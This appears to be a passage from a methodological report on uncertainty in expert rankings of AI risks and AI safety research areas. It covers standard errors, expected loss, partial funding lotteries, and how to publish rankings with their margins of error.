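| Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 1st | 3 | 16.6 | 3.9 |
| Oversight of LLM-agents | 4th | 9 | 15.0 | 5.0 |
| Previously unmeasured or latent capabilities | 6th | 16 | 13.9 | 5.4 |

An area can be excluded from first place if at least one other area leads it by about 3.2 standard errors, a threshold that includes a Bonferroni correction for 75 one-sided comparisons. All three leads are large enough. The strongest evidence against the last one comes from the area in sixth place, because 16 people rated it. Even if ratings varied as much everywhere as in the ten most disputed areas (a variance of 2.1), the sixth-place area would still lead by 4.1 standard errors.

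The normal curve is only a rough guide to three ratings, so the result should also be checked without it. "Optimization and loss landscape analysis", another area near the bottom of the list, averaged 2.00 for importance. Suppose its true average were 4.3, about the same as for latent capabilities, with 60% of researchers giving it a 5, 25% a 4, and 5% each a 3, 2 or 1. Three randomly chosen raters would then average 2.00 or less about 0.4% of the time. Eight areas had three importance ratings, so the chance that at least one of them would average this low by luck is about 3%.

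Deep learning theory's low scores are therefore unlikely to be due to chance. They could still be due to harsh raters, but those raters would have had to score the field more than two points lower than their colleagues would have, on a scale that spans only four points. The survey is fairly good evidence that these areas are not the most promising on the list, but not that they are worthless.

The top of the list is much less clear. On the same assumptions, the last five areas can all be ruled out of first place, but none of the first 45 can, so at least 45 of the 76 areas could be the most promising. Whether an area in between can be ruled out depends on how many raters it had. An area with five ratings, for example, is ruled out if its score is below about 10. Ruling an area out of the top 15 is harder still, because at least 15 others must be clearly above it, and many of the leading areas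 had too few raters to be clearly above anything.

So the complaint is mostly right about this survey. A foundation could use it to decide against making deep learning theory its flagship programme, but the 45 remaining candidates are too many for a shortlist. Less demanding standards would shorten the list but lead to more mistakes. Collecting more ratings would shorten it without that drawback, and would help most in the areas near the top that only three or four people have rated.

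## When does a decision depend on the exact order?

The order of two items matters to a funder only if the funder would treat them differently. A foundation that can pay for ten research areas will fund the second and the third alike, so it doesn't need to know which ranks higher. It does need to know which areas belong in the top ten, but a mistake there does little harm if the area the foundation leaves out is barely better than the one it funds instead.

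### Severe risks and useful actions

A funder couldn't decide where to spend from even a perfect ranking of risks, because money may hardly reduce the worst one. Suppose risk A has a 20% probability of causing a catastrophe, and a $10 million programme would lower it to 19.9%. Risk B has a 5% probability, and another $10 million programme would lower it to 4%. Although A is four times as likely as B, the programme against B achieves ten times the reduction for the same money.

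Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, a risk management standard that advises organisations to divide their effort in proportion to expected harm. That makes sense if effort is about equally effective against every risk, but the experts in the Delphi study weren't asked whether it is.

The study's two scenarios are not enough to answer this question. With pragmatic mitigations, the probability of catastrophe falls by about 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities, 9 for weapons and cyberattacks, and 8 for AI misalignment. Saeri and colleagues warn that these drops have several possible explanations. Experts may think that mitigations work especially well against these risks, or that some are already under way. The drops may also be large only because the probabilities started high and had more room to fall. The scenarios also leave out what the mitigations would cost, and a 10-point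 drop could cost far more for one risk than for another.

A government also should not ignore a severe risk just because the usual remedies look weak. Saeri and colleagues suggest that such a risk may call for different measures, such as restricting the use of AI systems, pausing development of the most advanced ones, or helping society adapt.

### Spreading a budget

The marginal value of a programme is the extra good that the next dollar would do there, given what funders have already spent. It usually falls as spending grows, because funders pay for the most promising projects first. Economists call this diminishing returns. The table shows the benefit, in arbitrary units, of each successive million dollars for three imaginary programmes:

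| Programme | First million | Second million | Third million | Fourth million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

A foundation with $4 million could give it all to A, the top programme, for a benefit of 20. If it instead gives $2 million to A and $1 million each to B and C, the benefit is 31.

Spreading the money also makes the order of A and B less important. Suppose the ranking reversed them, so that the figures for A really describe B. The spread budget would then produce 30, only one unit less than the best possible. The foundation that gave everything to A would get 16, when giving everything to B would have produced 20.

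Small donors have less room to spread their money across programmes. If the foundation had only $1 million, it should give it all to the best programme, and confusing A with B would lose two of a possible ten units. The exact order therefore matters more to someone with one grant to make than to a government with a large budget.

Some interventions are worth much more together than separately, and ranking them individually undervalues them. Suppose a foundation can spend $1 million on tests for dangerous abilities in AI models and $1 million on legal work for a rule requiring developers to act on such tests. Alone, the tests are worth 2 units and the legal work 1, but together they are worth 25. Both would rank below C individually, yet a foundation that funded both, plus the first $1 million for each of A and B, would get 43 units instead of 31.

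A single programme can have a similar threshold if it achieves almost nothing until it reaches a certain size. This may be true of the eight research areas that O'Brien and colleagues suggest for larger and longer programmes. All eight involve either security engineering, such as protecting the supply chain for AI software and hardware, or understanding how models work internally. A funder who judged these areas by what the first few million dollars would achieve might never fund them.

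### What does choosing the wrong item cost?

Suppose a government can eliminate one of two risks, at the same cost, and picks the one with the higher estimated probability of catastrophe. If the other risk is actually more likely, the government misses out on a further reduction in risk equal to the difference between their true probabilities.

Let d be the estimated lead and s the standard error of the difference. With normal errors and a flat prior, the true gap follows a normal distribution centred on d with standard deviation s. Averaging the loss over all possible gaps gives

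expected loss = s[φ(z) − zΦ(−z)], where z = d/s

As before, φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and Φ(−z) is the chance that the order is wrong.

Dangerous capabilities leads weapons and cyberattacks by 0.5 points, with a standard error of about 4, so z is 0.125. The expected loss is 4 × (0.396 − 0.125 × 0.450), or about 1.4 percentage points. The table compares this pair with two other pairs from the Delphi study and with an imaginary pair that has the same lead but a much smaller standard error.

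| Pair | Estimated lead (d) | Standard error (s) | Chance the order is wrong | Expected loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks | 0.5 | 4.0 | 45% | 1.4 |
| Imaginary pair, measured precisely | 0.5 | 0.5 | 16% | 0.04 |
| Dangerous capabilities, power centralization | 3.5 | 4.05 | 19% | 0.4 |
| Dangerous capabilities, false information | 8.7 | 3.4 | under 1% | 0.006 |

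The imaginary pair is about as likely to be in the wrong order as power centralization and dangerous capabilities, but a mistake about the imaginary pair is a tenth as serious. Its two true values are almost certainly close, so the government can choose either one. The estimates for dangerous capabilities and weapons are also close, but the true values could easily be several points apart in either direction.

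The expected loss is also the most it is worth giving up to learn the true order before choosing. Decision theorists call this the expected value of perfect information. More evidence is therefore worth most for pairs with close estimates and large errors. It is worth almost nothing for choosing between dangerous capabilities and false information, because a new survey is very unlikely to change the choice.

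Evidence can be useful without settling the order. If Saeri's team surveyed a second panel of the same size and pooled the answers, the government could expect to avoid about 0.9 of the 1.4 points. No decision requires a survey large enough to establish a half-point lead at the 5% level, because if the true gap is that small, choosing the wrong risk loses only half a point. The second survey is worthwhile because it might show a much larger gap.

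These figures depend on the flat prior. If someone expected true gaps to be typically about 4 points, the expected loss would be about 1.0 point, and a second survey would avoid about half of it. The second survey would avoid less if its panel shared the first panel's biases.

### When a poor ranking beats none

Some funders would act on a ranking even if most neighbouring items were practically tied. They argue that some interventions do so much more good than others that even a slight tendency to pick the better one is valuable.

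Suppose one programme achieves 10 units of benefit and another achieves 1. A funder who chooses between them by coin toss can expect 5.5 units, while one who follows a ranking that is right only 60% of the time can expect 6.4, which is 16% more. If the programmes achieved 1.1 and 1.0 units, the same ranking would add only 1%.

The gain is larger with a longer list. Suppose the true values of 20 programmes follow a log-normal distribution (their logarithms are normally distributed), and that the errors in the estimates are as large as the true differences on this logarithmic scale. Chance error makes up about the same share of the variation in O'Brien's importance scores. Compared with picking a programme at random, picking the top-ranked one would multiply the expected benefit by:

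- 1.3 if the middle 95% of programmes differ by a factor of 2
- 2.0 if they differ by a factor of 10
- 3.7 if they differ by a factor of 100

Even with errors twice as large as the true differences, the multiplier for a tenfold spread would be about 1.6. The top programme would still tend to do less good than estimated because of the winner's curse. The calculation also assumes that every estimate is equally noisy. If some are much noisier than others, the funder has to shrink the estimates first.

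Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, tested noisy rankings on 10,625 papers that a large machine learning conference rejected between 2017 and 2024. Each typically had three to five reviewers. Wang asked which of these papers the organisers should have accepted if they had had a few more places, and measured success by later citations.

Ranking the rejected papers by their average score worked better than drawing lots. When the extra places equaled 10% of the number of accepted papers, the papers chosen by score placed 6.6 percentile points higher in the citation rankings, on average, than randomly drawn ones would have. With 1% extra places, the advantage was 10.7 points.

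Wang was mainly interested in the "golden ticket", which lets one reviewer rescue a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. To imitate it, Wang ranked papers by how far their highest score exceeded the second highest, after adjusting for the average. With 10% extra places, this did about as well as a lottery and 7.75 points worse than ranking by average score. So a noisy average can be a better guide than one enthusiastic reviewer, although real reviewers might use a golden ticket based on information that their scores don't contain.

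The 6.6-point advantage is modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and Wang could find citation records for only 70% of the papers. The random draw used for comparison was also from all the rejected papers, good and bad, so the result doesn't show that scores can separate nearly tied papers.

The evidence on grants is weaker. Wang cites a study of 6,873 American heart, lung and blood research grants, which compared those that led to a highly cited paper with those that didn't. In random pairs with one grant from each group, reviewers had ranked the more successful grant higher only 52% of the time, when chance would give 50%. However, the study could only follow grants that had scored well enough to be funded. The scores might have predicted more if it had included rejected proposals.

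### How much do AI safety programmes differ?

The argument for using noisy rankings holds only if the true differences between options are large. For AI safety programmes, almost all the evidence of such differences comes from models rather than measurements. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* presents estimates made for the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. The unit is a quality-adjusted research year, which is a year's work done now by an average research scientist at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as making models robust against attack.

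The calculation multiplies the number of participants by several factors, including their chance of becoming researchers, their ability, the relevance of their later topics and a discount for work done in the future. It then subtracts the research that would have happened anyway and divides by the cost. The table shows the estimates based only on costs and numbers of participants, and the estimates after all the adjustments.

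| Programme | Cost | Research years per $1 million, early stage | Research years per $1 million, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 560 | 340 |
| Student group at a leading university | $350,000 | 520 | 140 |
| Summer course in machine learning safety | $330,000 | 190 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for high school students | $9 million | 15 | 4.7 |

The final estimates differ by a factor of about 70, and the order is the same at both stages. But the post describes its assumptions as "first-pass guesses", most made after a short moment of thought. It counts a professor as ten research scientists and a doctoral student as a tenth of one. It also discounts the value of research by 20% for each year of delay. The student group would rank first of the four with a very high discount rate and tie for last with a very low one.

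Multiplying guesses can make equally good programmes look very different. Suppose an analyst estimates the value of four equally good programmes by multiplying six factors for each, and each factor is typically off by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, the highest estimate will typically be about 30 times the lowest.

Some of the spread is probably real, however. The early estimates already differ by a factor of 37, mainly because the Atlas Fellowship cost so much per participant, and costs are easier to check than the relevance of someone's future research. On this evidence, a donor who cared only about technical safety research could reasonably prefer the stipends to the fellowship, though the fellowship also had broader aims that the model leaves out. The evidence for preferring the stipends to the student group is much weaker, since their final estimates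 differ by a factor of only 2.4.

These estimates also go out of date quickly. In a September 2025 comment on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, Claire Zabel pointed out that a line of research can go out of fashion within a few years, and that a group working with one political party may lose most of its value after an election. GiveWell, by contrast, can rely on health studies that took longer than most of the AI safety field has existed.

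### Drawing lots between near ties

A foundation can divide its money between two research areas, but it usually can't give half a fellowship to each of two applicants. If it can't rank two applicants for its last fellowship, it still has to choose one. Some funders use a partial lottery, in which they fund the clearly strong proposals, reject the clearly weak ones and draw lots among the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council began using lotteries in 2013, and the Swiss National Science Foundation followed in 2019.

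Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, set out a method for deciding who enters the draw:

1. Panel members score each proposal from 1 to 6.
2. A statistical model separates the quality of the proposals from the strictness of the panel members.
3. The model gives each proposal an expected rank and a 50% credible interval, a range that contains its true rank with a probability of 50%.
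4. The funder draws a provisional funding line at the expected rank of the last proposal it can afford.
5. It funds every proposal whose interval is wholly above the line and rejects every proposal whose interval is wholly below it. The proposals whose intervals contain the line enter the draw for the remaining grants.

Heyard and colleagues tried the method on applications for junior fellowships from February 2020. The medical panel had discussed 14 proposals and could fund seven. The method would have funded the first five, rejected the last five and drawn two winners from the four in the middle. Three of the five panels would have needed no draw, because there was a clear gap at the funding line.

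How many proposals enter the draw depends on the choice of interval. Heyard and colleagues call the 50% level a political choice, made to keep the groups small because lotteries are controversial. If the errors are normally distributed, a 95% interval would be almost three times as wide, and many more proposals would enter the draw.

Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, question whether the Swiss foundation needs a lottery, because its method already builds a complete probability model of the proposals' quality before drawing lots. Given such a model, at least one selection has the highest expected value. A lottery can't exceed that value, because its own expected value is an average over the selections it might produce.

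Goldberg's team argue that a lottery does make sense when a funder has only a range for each proposal's quality and can't put trustworthy probabilities on it. Suppose three proposals have overlapping ranges and the funder can afford one. Whichever it picks, the ranges allow another to be better. If it gives each proposal an equal chance, it has a one-in-three chance of picking the best, whatever the true order.

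Their method, called MERIT, extends this idea to any number of proposals and grants:

1. Give each proposal a range of plausible quality, such as the range from its lowest to its highest score. Proposals with overlapping ranges count as unordered.
2. With k grants to award, reject any proposal that has at least k others wholly above it. Fund any proposal that is certain to be among the best k.
3. For the rest, find the selection probabilities that give the best result in the worst case. The result is the expected number of the true top k that receive grants, and the worst case is the compatible order that makes this number smallest.
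4. Adjust the probabilities so that a proposal can never win a grant while one whose range is wholly above it misses out.
5. Draw the winners with these probabilities.

Goldberg and colleagues compared the two methods on 353 Swiss proposals from 2020 and got almost the same results from both. The Swiss method funded 28.0% of the proposals outright and put 3.7% into the draw, against 28.3% and 3.4% for MERIT. On conference reviews, where more of the ranges overlapped, the methods differed more. In the worst case, MERIT's selections included up to 19 percentage points more of the truly best papers than the Swiss method's did.

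### Objections to partial lotteries

MERIT does not account for how far two ranges overlap. The 95% intervals of the Delphi study's top five risks all overlap, so a government that could eliminate one of the five and used MERIT to choose would give each a 20% chance of being selected. False information would have the same chance as dangerous capabilities, although it almost certainly belongs below them. The chosen risk would have an average estimated probability of 18.0%, 3.5 percentage points below the highest of the five. Goldberg and colleagues accept that a funder with a trustworthy probability model may do better by choosing directly. Their method also assumes that every proposal costs the same, and they concede that it is harder to explain than a single funding line.

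Both the Swiss method and MERIT can also lower some proposals' chances when a grant is added. With the Swiss method and the 2020 data, raising the number of grants from 89 to 90 would have cut some proposals' chances from 75% to 52%, because the extra grant would have moved the funding line and changed which proposals were in the draw. Goldberg and colleagues prove that no method can always avoid this problem while also guaranteeing the best result in the worst case.

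Lotteries are meant to make small score differences matter less, but a small difference can still decide whether a proposal enters the draw. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, found that under existing designs, changing one review by one point could change a proposal's chance of a grant by more than 30 percentage points. They propose a lottery in which this chance rises in a straight line with the score, from 0% below a lower limit to 100% above an upper one. The funder chooses the slope, then shifts the line until the chances add up to the number of grants. With four proposals and two grants, for example, the chances might be 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%. A flatter slope limits the effect of any one review but gives weaker proposals a better chance.

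The most practical argument for lotteries is that they save time, even if they don't choose better proposals. The UK Metascience Unit, whose advice the 2026 paper quotes, expects panels to spend less time on arbitrary distinctions near the funding line, because members can "agree to disagree" and leave the choice to chance. If the proposals are nearly tied, the expected loss from choosing randomly is small, and the time saved may outweigh it.

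Lotteries can also help funders learn what their grants achieve. Applicants who win a draw differ from those who lose it only by chance, so a funder that follows both groups can estimate the effect of the money. But a clear answer may take many rounds, because few proposals may enter each draw. Only about 13 of the 353 Swiss proposals would have done so.

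## How should an uncertain ranking be published?

People often repeat rankings without their margins of error. In the Delphi study's main table, Saeri and colleagues list five risks by mean severity but print 95% intervals only for the probability of catastrophe, leaving the severity intervals to a chart in the supplement. The first three risks tie at 3.49, and their full names are in alphabetical order ("AI possessing dangerous capabilities", "Competitive dynamics", "Cyberattacks"). There is a one-in-six chance of that order arising by coincidence, but the tied risks may have been sorted alphabetically.

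The paper also contains several versions of the result. In the abstract, Saeri's team list the five risks in the order of the table, and in the discussion they list them by probability of catastrophe. In the executive summary and the conclusion, they list only four, starting with weapons and cyberattacks. They leave out competitive dynamics, which tied for the highest severity, but keep false information, the lowest of the five. They don't mention in any of these passages that the five scores are within 0.05 points of one another.

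### From the paper to the headlines

In a heading on the project's results page, MIT shortens the list of most severe risks to three: dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics and weaponization. Power centralization is left out because it scored 0.02 points below the lowest of these.

The title of MIT Sloan's article *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* has two problems. The experts rated severity, not urgency, and only 68 to 120 of them rated each of the five risks.

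International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) includes "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities" in its headline. This seems to turn an average probability of about 20% into a share of people. If every expert had given a catastrophe a 20% chance, the average would be 20%, but none of them would have thought a catastrophe likely. The article's description mentions a 20% chance but applies it to AI as a whole, which is a probability Saeri's team never asked for.

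Airia, a company that sells software for managing AI systems, published a longer summary, *What 272 AI Experts Think You Should Be Worried About* (2026). It includes the sentence "The result is not a ranking", followed by a table that orders the five risks from highest to lowest probability of catastrophe, without intervals. The table isn't a correct top five on that measure, because AI misalignment and governance failure both belong above false information. Airia also calls the study a "calibrated probability map", although Saeri's team warn that the numbers are not calibrated.

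In a workshop abstract, O'Brien and colleagues summarize their survey of research areas more carefully. They list their top five areas as "some of the most promising" and don't number them, so they claim only that these areas belong to a leading group. However, they write that they surveyed 53 experts on 105 areas, and a reader could easily assume that all 53 judged each area, when only three to nine people answered each question about the top five.

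In the full report's summary, O'Brien and colleagues point out that capability forecasting ranks first, a rank that depends on very few ratings, and that six of the top ten approaches involve better tests for dangerous capabilities. The second finding is more reliable because it doesn't depend on any one approach, although dividing such tests into many approaches gave them more chances to fill the top ten.

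### Forms of display

A publisher can present the same scores in several ways:

| Display | What it shows | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted bars | Sizes of the gaps between scores | Chance error |
| Score intervals | Precision of each score | Which pairs clearly differ |
| Rank intervals | Places each item could hold | Sizes of the gaps, and some clear orders between pairs |
| Tiers | Broad groups | Near ties across a boundary |
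| Pairwise chart | Strength of evidence for each pair | The overall picture, if the list is long |
| Alphabetical list with scores | Each item's score | Which items lead, until somebody sorts them |

Sorted bars show a near tie better than numbered places do. Bars for 3.49 and 3.44 differ in length by less than 2%, which most readers would barely notice. But without intervals, readers can't tell whether a visible gap is larger than the chance error.

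Score intervals fix that but encourage readers to judge differences by overlap, which is too strict a test. Wright and colleagues suggest drawing two intervals on each line. In their chart of American commuting times, the inner one covers 77.5% and suits comparisons between two states, while the outer one covers 90% and shows how precise each state's average is. *When (not) to trust the overlap in confidence intervals* is more sceptical of adjusted intervals, warning that they need strict assumptions that most social science data don't meet. It proposes a triangular chart of pairwise differences instead. Armstrong and Poirier (2025), in *Decoupling Visualization and Testing when Presenting Confidence Intervals*, also treat displaying estimates and testing differences as separate tasks.

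A triangular chart of the Delphi study's top five could show the chance that the risk in each row is more likely to end in catastrophe than the risk in each column, using the probabilities calculated earlier:

| | Weapons and cyberattacks | Power centralization | Competitive dynamics | False information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 55% | 81% | 92% | over 99% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | | 75% | 86% | 98% |
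| Power centralization | | | 63% | 90% |
| Competitive dynamics | | | | 87% |

A table comparing every pair is easy to read for five risks, but one for the 76 research areas would need 2,850 cells. For long lists, Wright and colleagues offer a column that compares every item with one reference item and shades those that clearly differ from it. With Colorado as the reference, 39 of the other 50 places clearly differ and 11 don't. An agency that works on the risk of AI-assisted attacks could use that risk as its reference and ignore comparisons among the others.

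An alphabetical list is the most cautious format, but it leaves funders to rank the items themselves. Alphabetical order works better within a tier, where the publisher has already decided not to rank the items.

### MIT's interactive pages

Readers of the project's website can choose between several measures of severity on MIT's *Severity Rankings* page, or see the full distribution of the experts' answers. MIT's *Expert Concern Rankings* page orders the risks by how much they concern the experts. Readers who try several views will see the order of the risks change, which a printed top five can't show.

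Chance error gets much less attention. The severity page shows sorted bars by default, and the instructions don't mention intervals. MIT also describes the bars as the percentage "who chose" catastrophic, though each expert spread 100 points over five levels. This confuses a probability with a share of people, as the International Business Times headline did.

The full distribution shows how the experts, on average, spread their points between mild and catastrophic outcomes. It can't replace an interval, because it doesn't show how precisely the survey measured that average. A survey of 10,000 experts could produce an equally wide distribution and still measure its average very precisely. MIT's *Severity × Likelihood Heatmap* has the same limit, but it shows whether two risks with the same mean severity differ in their chances of a catastrophe, and it includes the experts' comments.

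On another page, MIT plots each risk as a point, with expected severity on one axis and the likelihood of significant harm on the other. Near ties appear as points close together, so this view probably does the most to discourage readers from focusing on exact ranks. Adding error bars would also show how uncertain each estimate is.

### Does stating uncertainty lower trust?

Publishers may leave out intervals because they fear that admitting uncertainty will cost them trust. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 participants read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, some also saw a numerical range, and others saw a sentence saying that the true figure could be somewhat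 higher or lower. They then rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Version | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate only | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with a verbal warning | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The range had no significant effect on either kind of trust, while the verbal warning lowered both. Across the first four experiments, ranges reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and explicit verbal warnings reduced it by 0.55. People who disliked immigration already trusted migration figures less, but a statement of uncertainty affected them no differently from anyone else.

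Calling a figure "estimated" did not make people more likely to see it as uncertain, so a publisher can't rely on that word as a caveat.

The last experiment ran on the BBC News website in October 2019, with 1,531 readers. Those told that unemployment was 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)" saw the figure as less certain than those told only 3.9%, but trusted it about as much. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) point to a growing body of research suggesting that openness about statistical uncertainty doesn't undermine credibility.

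These experiments tested single figures, not rankings, but the BBC's format would also work for a rank. For example, the United Kingdom's place in the PISA mathematics results could read "13th (between 7th and 23rd)".

However, keeping trust high isn't always the right aim, because people should trust a score from three raters less than one from 16. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range in their second experiment, readers' sense of how uncertain the figure was did not change significantly. Readers may have had no way to judge whether a range was wide. A list of intervals makes this easier because readers can compare one item's interval with the others.

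### Do readers use the intervals?

People may notice an interval and still follow the order of the estimates. *Communicating Data Quality in On-Demand Curation* (2016) describes an experiment in which participants ranked products from tables of data. Those who saw exact figures agreed with a reference order about 85% of the time, and those who saw intervals agreed 89% of the time. The researchers had expected little change because the intervals were fairly narrow, so the result doesn't show that people would also ignore wide ones.

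Intervals around averages can also give a false impression of how much individuals differ. In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) compared these intervals with prediction intervals, which show the range of individual outcomes. They found that the intervals around averages could mislead readers about the size of an effect.

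*Dispersion vs Disparity* (2022) reports a related experiment with 281 people who saw charts of differences between social groups. Those who saw intervals around the averages were more willing to attribute the differences to group members' personal traits than those who saw the range of individual outcomes, but the effect was small (about 0.2 standard deviations).

These results suggest that the AI surveys should show how much the experts disagree as well as how precisely the survey measured their average. *The Risks of Ranking* (2022) gives an example from research on how accurately people read four types of chart. The most common accuracy ranking held for only about 22% of people, even though the averages were precise. Saeri's team could report how many of the experts who rated both dangerous capabilities and power centralization gave the first a higher probability of catastrophe.

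Readers' preferences also differ. In *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?* (2020), 42 participant comments praised ordinary intervals for allowing quick analysis with clear figures. Another 31 praised violin plots, whose width varies with how plausible each value is, for showing information that ordinary intervals leave out. Violin plots could suit a top five, while ordinary intervals would be easier to read in a list of 76.

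### Health warnings

School league tables have caused the same argument for decades. Foley and Goldstein's (2012) British Academy report, *Measuring success*, recommended that every league table carry a prominent "health warning". Times Higher Education endorsed many of the report's recommendations in *The ‘damaging culture of league tables’*, even though the magazine publishes university rankings itself.

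A warning may not be enough. In a later guide for head teachers, Harvey Goldstein of the University of Bristol admitted that people often ignore caveats. The experiments on trust also suggest that a vague warning lowers confidence without identifying which results are weak. In the survey of research areas, such a warning would cast as much doubt on deep learning theory's fairly well-supported low rankings as on the poorly supported order of the top five.

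Goldstein and Myers (1996), in *Freedom of information*, had proposed something more specific than the warnings on tobacco advertisements. They wanted publishers to explain prominently why the information was suspect, and drafted a code of practice with several requirements that would also suit AI rankings:

- Estimates of uncertainty should cover the choice of measurements and models as well as sampling error.
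- Comparisons should be fair, which for schools means adjusting for pupils' backgrounds. In an expert survey, it could mean adjusting for how strict each rater is.
- Publishers should give several indicators where possible, instead of a single summary score.
- The institutions in a ranking should have the right to question its accuracy, and should get the data they need to do so.

Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* follows the third of these rules by giving separate top tens for importance and cost-effectiveness. The separate lists show that shared tools and procedures tend to be cost-effective, while the most important priorities tend to need governments or large institutions, a difference that a single combined list would have hidden.

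It was not obvious who would enforce the code. Goldstein and Myers suggested starting with professional bodies and perhaps later appointing an ombudsperson. For AI rankings, a journal or funder could require the same information before publishing or paying for a survey.

### Should publication stop?

Goldstein and George Leckie went further in 2008, arguing that school league tables don't give parents the information they need and should no longer be published. Foley and Goldstein suggested a milder alternative, in which institutions use the tables privately to improve. By 2013, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had decided not to publish school performance indicators.

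One objection to withholding results is that it looks evasive. Goldstein and Myers quote London's former education authority, which feared being called secretive if it didn't publish exam results. The authority also thought parents had a right to the most useful information. Goldstein and Myers reply that this right doesn't extend to seriously misleading information.

Another objection is that others will rank the data anyway. Saeri's team published their data, so anyone could sort the risks even if the paper had listed them alphabetically. Airia's table shows how easily this happens. Keeping the data private would prevent such rankings, but would also stop other researchers from checking the results or calculating better intervals.

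The case for withholding is also weaker for AI risks than for schools, because a low place can unfairly harm a school but not a risk. It can harm a research field, though, if funders avoid it because three people gave it low marks. There is therefore more reason to avoid numbered places in the survey of research areas, and its organisers could publish all the scores and ratings without numbering the areas from 1 to 76.

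### Two findings rewritten

The main severity finding of the Delphi study could read:

> In late 2025, specialists scored AI risks in their own fields for severity over the next five years. The highest average scores, all between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, went to competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, false information, power centralization, and weapons and cyberattacks. These scores are too close to rank the five risks.

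The five risks are now in alphabetical order and are described only as the highest scoring, not as certain to be the most severe. Saeri's team could add how many other risks might belong in the top five, which they can calculate from their data. A newspaper could still get a headline from this version, such as "Experts put five AI risks level at the top".

For the survey of research areas, the finding could read:

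Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 researchers rated the areas of AI safety research they knew, with about five people rating each area. Several kinds of testing and monitoring scored well for importance and for the progress $10 million could bring in two years. The few people who rated the mathematical theory of deep learning gave much of it low scores. Readers cannot tell from the survey which area is most promising, because dozens could rank first.

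"Dozens" is deliberately vague because the earlier estimate of at least 45 candidates is rough. O'Brien's team could use the individual ratings to improve that estimate.

A publisher should also put the following information next to any ranking of this kind:

- the criterion, including the exact question, the scenario and the period it covers
- the number of people who rated each item, beside its score
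- a rank interval for each item, and whether the guarantee covers one item or the whole list
- any items left out, and why (Saeri's team left AI welfare out of their charts because the severity scale didn't cover harm to AI systems, and they warn that its low ratings don't mean it is unimportant)
- the dates when the experts made their judgements
- the other formulas the publisher tried, and which items moved most (such as access control in the survey of research areas)
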